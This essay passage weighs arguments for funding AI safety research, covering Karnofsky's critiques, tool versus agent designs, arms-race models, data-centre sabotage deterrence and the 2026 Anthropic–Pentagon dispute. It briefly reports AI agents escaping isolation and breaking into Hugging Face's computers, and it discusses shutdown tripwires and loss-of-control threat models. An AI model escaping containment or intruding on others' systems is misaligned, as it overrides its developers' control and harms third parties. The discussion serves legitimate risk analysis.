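The Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, became the field's largest philanthropic funder. According to the 2015 review, the organization's staff thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the important work later, when the danger was easier to understand, and make the early work redundant. They decided to go ahead because AI might arrive sooner than expected, because a research field takes years to build, and because some of the work would help with nearer problems such as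 surveillance.

One of GiveWell's arguments is dubious. GiveWell did not know whether the signatories of the 2015 open letter believed that humanity might lose control of AI. If they did, GiveWell saw a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging much with the question, and GiveWell counted this as a reason for concern too, since the people best placed to examine the danger might not be doing so. That may justify caution, but the signatories' beliefs are not evidence of the danger if either answer would have been taken as support for it.

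In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel supports further growth of the field but says the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had inspired.

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety. Campaigners often cite a worldwide figure of about $100 million a year, which is probably too low by now. Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research in one call for proposals in 2025, and the British government gave what is now its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. Companies do not report their safety spending separately, and their promises are not a reliable guide to it. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024, *Fortune*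 reported that the team, which OpenAI had already dissolved, had never received that computing power.

On any estimate, far less is spent on AI safety research than on infrastructure. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Even if safety spending has reached $1 billion a year, these four companies spend that much in about twelve hours. The ratio doesn't show how much safety research the world needs, since making a technology safe may cost far less than building it. But the companies can afford to spend more on safety, as one per cent of their capital budget would be over $7 billion.

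### Karnofsky's case against the institute

GiveWell (2010) wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The following year Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's main donors, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from the expected norm. He admitted that it was hard to judge their value when nobody knew how far off such machines were, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

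Karnofsky's long critique of 2012 began by supposing that the institute had a proof that its machine would be friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone then switched the machine on. He quoted the computer engineer Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers have spent decades proving their systems secure and still discover that a proof was wrong or had defined security badly. A proof of friendliness would be harder, and nobody would get a trial run. Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be unimportant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

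He then criticised the institute for publishing little for its size, having few impressive endorsements, avoiding tests of its own abilities, and letting somebody steal more than a fifth of a year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a dedicated fund and wait, since withholding it might push the institute to improve. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and largely agreed. He said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

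Karnofsky's doubts about relevance have held up fairly well, because engineers later built neural networks that cannot read and rewrite their own goals. But he was criticizing only one theory and one small charity. In the same essay he called reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy, so a reader who agreed with his whole critique could still have funded different research elsewhere.

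### Tools and agents

Karnofsky suggested building advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. A tool, in his sense, works out which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and it has no aim that deceiving the driver would serve. He thought nearly all software could work this way, including software far more intelligent than people, and that a superhuman tool might even help researchers design a safe agent. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

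Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that tools have dangers of their own, and that comparing such designs was part of the institute's job. Nobody can check a ten-thousand-step plan for curing a disease at a glance, the way a driver can check a route. A person who carries out such a plan without understanding it has more or less let the machine act.

Others answered that somebody would build agents whatever the institute recommended, because agents save their owners work. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to launch an untested agent to gain power would not apply a theory of friendliness either. This is a good reply, and it suggests a need for security measures to stop people from launching such agents. Friendliness research could not provide those measures.

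By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his shift from sceptic to advocate of funding work on the risks of AI, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details. He had assumed that AI researchers ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more of them, he found that they were mostly uninterested, or afraid of seeming unserious. He expected them to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but it got a good deal of favourable attention. The criticisms seemed weak to him, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

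Most of that is evidence about other people's opinions. Finding that the experts had not thought about a danger removes a reason to dismiss it, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Similarly, the argument about tools wasn't weaker just because nobody else had used it.

Karnofsky's technical reasons were better. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools, and large neural networks made it hard to see how a system had reached its answer. Events since then support both sides of his earlier dispute. Language models such as GPT-3 were close to tools, much as he had predicted in 2012. Developers then turned such models into agents by letting them carry out the actions they proposed and feeding back the results. He had hoped programmers would leave out this step from advice to action, but it proved very easy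 to add.

### A small chance of saving everyone

Karnofsky's two estimates, multiplied together, give less than a 1% chance that a theory of friendliness would be relevant and also work. Many supporters of the institute told him that even a tiny chance would be enough, given the stakes. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a scenario in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to torture and kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by stakes will hand over the money, and will do so again for every stranger who names a big enough number.

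In 2011 Karnofsky explained mathematically why a donor should not multiply in this way. Suppose the effects of charities follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in some unit of good, and a fundraiser claims an effect of X. If the typical error in such a claim is as large as the claim itself, the best estimate of the true effect is:

X / (1 + X²)

A donor should then expect less as a fundraiser's claim grows: 0.5 from a claim of 1, about 0.1 from a claim of 10, and about 0.01 from a claim of 100.

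That result depends on the bell curve, which makes enormous effects almost impossible from the start. Some past efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, did vastly more good than an ordinary charity. A curve that allows for such efforts would discount large claims much less. The formula is still a useful warning about figures like eight lives per dollar, where the uncertainty is at least as large as the estimate.

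The institute's leaders agreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky told the mathematician John Baez in 2011 that he put the chance of extinction through badly designed AI well above 10%. He said that if someone could show it was below 1%, AI would probably be the wrong place for extra money, because other neglected dangers would matter more. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about whether the probability was tiny.

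A donor has to distinguish the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that a particular gift prevents one. The first may be 1% or 10%, far higher than the chance that the mugger's threat is real. The second is much smaller. In the first row of the table, a $10 million gift has a one in 10,000 chance of saving humanity and will most likely make no difference to whether it survives. At $5,000 a life, the same sum spent on mosquito nets would save about 2,000 people with near certainty. People wear seat belts to guard against risks smaller than one in 10,000, so it isn't foolish to prefer the research. But a donor who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody has a good reason to prefer the nets.

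The case for funding is more convincing when it counts only people alive now, because Karnofsky's objection is more damaging to the version that counts future generations. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. By that reasoning, almost any project that claims to reduce the risk of extinction would beat almost any ordinary charity, and nobody could measure whether it had reduced the risk by that much.

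### Mars and Alpha Centauri

Andrew Ng compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars to explain why he did not work on it himself. Conn reports that at a conference in December 2015 Ng compared it to travel to Alpha Centauri instead, and thought that unemployment would be the biggest challenge. He also said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI. Ng therefore did not reject premise (5) outright, and the disagreement at the conference was mostly about when to start.

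Shane Legg of DeepMind answered him there that it was better to prepare for such a large change beforehand than to look for good answers after people needed them. Stuart Russell later offered a different comparison with Mars, in which humanity is already working on a plan to move there but has given no thought to what it will breathe on arrival. Russell's comparison fits the situation better now, when companies openly say that they are trying to build superintelligence, than it did in 2015. Ng and LeCun also raised the possibility of another "AI winter", a long period in which research stalls, but none has come in the eleven years since.

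The comparison with Mars also leaves out a difference in warning time. A settlement on Mars would take generations to fill up, and its inhabitants could track their population as it grew, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close AI is to becoming a threat.

Early research can still be a waste if others would later have done the same work. If that was true of nine tenths of what donors funded in 2015, the price in the first row of the table would rise from $12.50 to $125 a life, which is still cheap. Redundancy on that scale would not defeat the case for early funding, but it would if the effect were already a hundred times smaller.

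### Whether safety money sped up AI

Some critics think the money did harm, because much of it helped to create the companies now racing to build superintelligence. The Singularity Institute itself at first wanted AI developed quickly. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*. He put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%, expected a war fought with nanotechnology, and wrote that he was not being "picky" about which kind of singularity he would accept. Even after the institute changed course, its message could backfire. In Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a listener took the 2009 talks about poor human decisions as one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible.

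Investors met founders through the same circle. Thiel, who funded the institute, met DeepMind's founders through one of its events and became their first major investor. Tallinn also invested early. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant was a small part of the $1 billion OpenAI's founders had announced, but nearly a quarter of the donations OpenAI says it received. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI in 2015, joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round.

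The usual defence is that other people would have built the technology anyway. This is partly right, since Google researchers invented the network design behind today's language models, and Google had far more money than OpenAI. But if Open Philanthropy's $30 million was too little to speed OpenAI up, it may also have been too little to make OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money, and that kind of influence is very hard to measure.

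Research results can also speed up AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. They wanted a way to convey goals that nobody can write in code. The method also made chatbots much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, set off the commercial race later that year.

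Christiano defended the work in 2023. He argued that the method had brought the boom forward only a little, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers had to solve this easy problem before they could study harder ones. Both claims are plausible, but Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody can test what would have happened after 2017 without it. An estimate of the value of safety research should therefore give some weight to the last row of the table.

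### Progress that would have happened anyway

Even harmless safety research can achieve less than its funders think. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined the tests researchers use to measure safety. They scored dozens of language models for general ability, using the first principal component of the models' results on ordinary tests, and checked how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score. Several correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods. More capable models generally did better on it. A company could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work, and report an improvement in safety.

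Other tests gave different results. More capable models scored worse on a test that rewards models for lacking knowledge useful for making weapons, so a good score required deliberate effort.

Ren and colleagues did not claim that a more truthful model is worthless. If truthfulness improves with general ability, that is welcome, but companies already have strong reasons to pay for general ability. Bostrom's point about incentives therefore applies here, since a donor's money is best spent on work that no company would fund. Which work that is has changed since 2013. Customers want AI systems that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, so much of the alignment work once considered neglected now has commercial value. But few customers will pay more for evidence that a system would still accept correction if it became much more intelligent than its makers.

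The cost estimate should count only work that nobody else would have paid for. Suppose that the field now spends $1 billion a year, that companies would have paid for nine tenths of the extra work anyway, and that the work has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of harming. The last two assumptions each multiply the cost of saving a life by ten, raising it from $1,250 to $125,000. A private donor could save more people for the same money with mosquito nets. A government that values its citizens' lives at $10 million each should still pay, and could charge the companies that create the risk.

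## Whether the greater danger is military use and rivalry between states

Governments could pay for safety research, but they also run armies, and critics make three claims about this. Two are already familiar: the military-fear objection, that armed people are the real danger, and the race argument, that rivals make caution futile. The third is that warnings about superintelligence backfire, because governments learn from them how much power it would bring. If so, even if the argument for funding is sound, its supporters might do better to keep quiet about it.

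### Armies that never get tired

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997, contains an early use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used it for systems at least as capable as a human brain that could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble people.

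*Nanotechnology and International Security* argues that in the Cold War, people limited weapons production more than materials did. Engineers and soldiers get tired, make mistakes, and sometimes refuse to fight in a senseless war. If machines replaced them, a government could order a war economy into action without delay or resistance. A fully automated economy could also build copies of its own factories, so a head start would grow. If the factories doubled in number every year, a country that started two years late would face four times as many weapons as it had. The paper is mainly about molecular machines that might double every fifteen minutes, in which case an hour's delay would mean a disadvantage of sixteen to one.

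Each country would therefore want to start building first and, once the two forces were in close contact, to strike first. Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead, but he expected fear of such a lead to start a race. He found the idea of machines beyond human control frightening, and the idea of such machines at war with each other more frightening. Nobody has built the molecular machines he described, so we can learn little from his most extreme numbers, but his point about soldiers and engineers who never tire or refuse does not depend on those machines.

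Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) warned that smaller groups could be dangerous too. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, which limited them to governments. Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might require only knowledge, and that companies would develop them for profit. He also reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's crimes appalled Joy, but he saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski wrote that if people kept control of intelligent machines, a tiny elite would own the most important ones. In that case, even machines that always obeyed their owners could be an existential threat, because the elite would no longer need anyone else's work and might exterminate everybody else or let them die out.

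Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh presented the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires, six months after the institute's letter on AI research. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. They wanted a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, such as armed quadcopters that hunt people who match a description. The ban would not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The signatories granted that machines could spare their owners' soldiers, but feared that this would make it easier to go to war. They also expected the weapons to be cheap and need no rare materials, and so to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords.

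The letter does not mention superintelligence, and most of what it describes would not be an existential catastrophe. Quadcopters could massacre the people of a town, for example, without ending humanity. Russell and Tegmark supported both of the institute's 2015 letters, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two dangers.

Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, objected that some of the riskiest military uses of AI, such as early warning, do not involve selecting a target. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A program in his place would not have selected a target, but its mistake could have started a nuclear war. Geist wanted AI researchers to monitor weapons development and build informal contacts with experts in rival countries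 ("Track II" diplomacy), on which governments could later base agreements. His doubts about a ban were reasonable, since states regularly discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in the ten years after the letter but did not agree on a ban.

### Whether people are the real problem

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a broader objection, which they call the argument from human frailty. It concerns careless people as well as violent ones:

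- AI can threaten humanity only through some human failing, such as a designer's oversight, a user's excessive trust or a regulator's bias.
- Reducing these failings would therefore reduce the threat.
- We already have other good reasons to reduce them.
- So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which machines take over.

They think the conclusion does not follow, because people can work on both problems and may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The claim that every disaster requires a human failing is also doubtful. Several research teams might each publish harmless results that are dangerous in combination. If this counts as a failing, so does the cause of any technological disaster, and the advice to avoid failings is no practical guide. If it does not count, some disasters can happen without a failing.

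The argument leaves out the need to understand how a technology failed, even when people are at fault. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, the designers of later aircraft needed to know how repeated changes in pressure had cracked the metal, even if the Comet's designers were to blame. Similarly, OpenAI's staff failed to isolate their agents in July 2026, and the next team still needs to know how the agents got out.

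Swoboda and colleagues are probably right that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. They give the example of software for designing medicines. It had no goals of its own, yet researchers easily repurposed it to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons.

AI could pose a risk of both misuse and loss of control. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 19%, and eliminating either risk would reduce it to 10%. A donor would then need to know which risk is cheaper to reduce, and that might not be the one critics find more plausible.

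In practice the two dangers are linked. An army could give a clever program vehicles, weapons, protected computers and orders to resist interference. This weakens the common objection that a program has no hands or money, which is raised against premise (4), that people may be unable to correct a running machine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between states would encourage secrecy and leave less time and money for alignment, so fewer people would be able to notice that something was wrong. Weapons programmes can also cause accidents in peacetime. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

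Progress on alignment can also make military use more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mention the suggestion that states have seldom used biological weapons partly because these weapons are likely to infect the user. An AI system that might turn on its owner would be a poor weapon for the same reason, at least if the owner knew of the danger. A reliable way to make AI systems obey would remove that deterrent. The military-fear objection is most useful here, because it shows that alignment research alone could help a general planning a war of conquest. But preventing military use would not make an unreliable system safe for a company to use.

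### A race in numbers

In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the new technologies were inevitable and that people should oversee them instead of giving them up. The philosopher David Chalmers noted that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion and decide not to. But Carl Shulman (2011) pointed out that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which would make it hard for rival states to hold back from developing it.

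*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster.

Suppose a strong team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.1. Subtracting safety from capability gives the strong team a score of 0.3 and the weaker team 0.4, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 10%.

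If the strong team knew its rival's capability, it would not accept this. Its choice would depend on enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The strong team then cuts its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.5 that the weaker team cannot beat even with no precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. When e is 0.5, the strong team can keep its safety level at 0.6. The weaker team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3 to overtake it, so its expected value from winning would be less than 0.3. Its expected value from losing is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to try.

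Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The last case is less odd than it sounds, since researchers may know what staff and computers they have without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety level:

s = μ / (e·n), or 1 if that is smaller

Here n is the number of teams, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e·s more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway. The formula gives the safety level at which these effects balance. With μ = 1, the model gives the following chances of disaster:

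| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster likelier throughout the table, so merging projects and building trust should help. Disaster is always least likely when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. More teams can help only when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

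The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real states. The model also makes the highest score win with certainty. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a formula in which luck matters:

chance that team 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores, e is the constant of about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With scores of 0.4 and 0.3, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 99% when m is 50. In this model, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because states often find that they are too far apart to bother racing. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when small leads are very decisive. The most surprising result of the 2013 model therefore depends on an assumption that may be false.

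The atomic bomb offers some support for both views. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But Joy recalls that some physicists suggested stopping after Germany's defeat and Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, so learning that a rival is out of the race helps only if someone is then willing to stop.

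Another simplification matters more for premise (5), that people should fund the research in advance. The model assumes that a team loses one unit of speed for every unit of safety it gains. If research cut that loss to a tenth, the effect in the model would be the same as raising μ from 1 to 10. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to about 10%. In this model, the race argument is therefore a reason to fund research into precautions that slow a team so little that even a reckless one would take them, although the argument is often treated as a reason to despair of safety research because the winner may not use it.

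### Whether racing is in a state's interest

The 2013 model has no option to stop, and it treats a disaster as no worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause, and for which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.

A simplified version of their game gives the main idea. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs C. Pausing is perfectly safe, and a race has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. Two equal states that make the same choice have equal chances of winning, and a state that races alone always wins. One state's expected results are:

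| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when the catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good (C above about 2.3). If the rival races, racing is better whatever C is, because the harm from catastrophe is the same in both rows. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result in a different model, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be.

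The result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer independently had a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance with two would be about 28%. A state would then do better to pause, even against a racing rival, once C was above about 2.8. The argument that "they will build it anyway" therefore justifies racing only if joining in makes a catastrophe no more likely, or if losing to the rival would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

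When C is high enough that both states would rather pause together than race, but too low for either to want to pause alone, a joint pause depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which a confident leader pauses but a state that is behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, restraint is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

Almost anyone would say that human extinction is more than 2.3 times as bad as supremacy is good. States may still race because their leaders don't believe the risk is as high as 15%. If the risk were 1%, a state would prefer to pause alongside a pausing rival only if it considered extinction more than 49 times as bad as supremacy is good. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% loosely on surveys of researchers, whose extinction estimates are rough, and they assume that a pause removes the whole risk,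 which favors pausing. Two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that a state should race whatever its rival does, arguing that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that enthusiasts may overestimate the benefits of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a model in which, when the rivalry is only moderately hostile, a state that is behind holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. On this view, a government that announces a race for survival may help push a rival into racing.

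Rivalry is only one cause of haste. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes it from two others: developers prefer benefits now to benefits later, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Both would still apply to an American company if every Chinese laboratory closed, so a company that blames China for its speed may be giving only part of the explanation.

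### Whether warnings start races

Tomasik (2013) thought there was a decent chance that governments would build the first general AI, and that a hostile race would lead them to take more risks. He also wondered whether people should say so openly, since that might speed up the race. Ten years later, according to Swoboda and colleagues, a *Nature* editorial complained that talk of AI doomsday feeds competition between nations.

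In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that describing AI development as a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals feel insecure and discourages cooperation. A real race would also add pressure to cut corners, risk conflict, and concentrate power in the winner's hands. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared project instead. Geist's title was unhelpful by their standard, although his advice about informal diplomacy was close to theirs.

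Warnings have backfired before. In 1939 Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a very powerful bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter helped to start the American atomic programme. Sixty years later Ayman al-Zawahiri, then an ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make.

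In both cases the warning was that somebody could use the weapon. The early writers on AI also warned that nobody could control it, which should discourage generals from wanting it. But a leader who believes their claims about its power and doubts the warning about control will want a superintelligence more after hearing their argument. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a leader who thinks this doesn't need Bostrom to explain why superintelligence is attractive.

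Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the recent surge of investment. They think ChatGPT more likely caused the surge, which then led to more warnings. The games between states also suggest that a credible warning could help, since a leader persuaded that the risk is 15% rather than 1% has much more reason to accept a mutual pause.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

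In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a more forceful solution in "Superintelligence Strategy". They argued that if one state came close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of the machine, so the rivals would sabotage the project first. The three called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed.

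A state that wanted to stop a rival could start with spying, go on to covert attacks on the software or the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these threats clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They opposed a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists.

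The proposal does not require the rivals to trust each other, as a treaty would, but each must know how close the other is. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous system may look from outside like one for a better chatbot, and a new algorithm may not be visible at all. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side mistook an ordinary project for a bid for supremacy, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 40%.

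Sabotage may also achieve little. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. A state whose data centres were attacked might build the next ones underground, which would make its progress harder to see and another mistake more likely. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

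Gubrud treated the temptation to strike first as the main danger of such a confrontation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same temptation to keep both sides cautious. They may be right for a while, if both governments can see the large data centres and prefer quiet sabotage to missiles. But the threat of attack is least likely to deter a side that thinks it is weeks from success, because that side has the most to gain by pressing on.

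### Washington, Anthropic and Beijing in 2026

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave his reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using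 Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a judge in California suspended the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while the case continued.

The dispute supports the objection that military use is the greater danger, since a powerful state wanted fewer limits on its use of AI and punished a company for insisting on limits. But Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because the machines might not do what their commanders intended, so his concerns about the contract included control as well as misuse.

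The dispute's implications for the race argument are less clear. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's decision, as one would expect if a rival always steps in. But OpenAI said its agreement ruled out the same two uses. If the terms are as strict as OpenAI claims, Anthropic's stand may have helped establish a limit that its competitor then adopted. OpenAI published only parts of the agreement, so outsiders cannot easily check how strict the terms are.

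The race argument in Washington is mostly about China. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute cited a plan for artificial superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced. The plan is good evidence of one Chinese company's ambitions, but it does not show what the Chinese government would do if the United States proposed that both countries stop.

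The two governments have taken some steps towards cooperation. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The announcement came less than two weeks after Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down.

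According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term "super intelligence". China's statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, though Beijing also said it valued Washington's choice of words. A dialogue under either name does not commit either country to slow down. On the same day, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

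The incident channel may matter sooner than the dialogue. Washington and Moscow kept building missiles for decades after they set up their hotline in 1963, but each could ask the other what was happening. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents were responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital's computers instead, Beijing could easily have taken it for an American attack.

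## What the motives and politics of the warnings do and do not show

Critics of the warnings often attack the speakers instead of the argument. They say that the warnings advertise AI products, lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or distract people from the harm AI already does. None of these charges contradicts premises (1) to (4), so AI could be an existential threat even if every charge were true. But the charges can still affect whom we should believe and what we should do. The 2026 dispute over whether to slow AI down is a good test, because nearly everyone in it had something to gain.

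### The warnings of 2026

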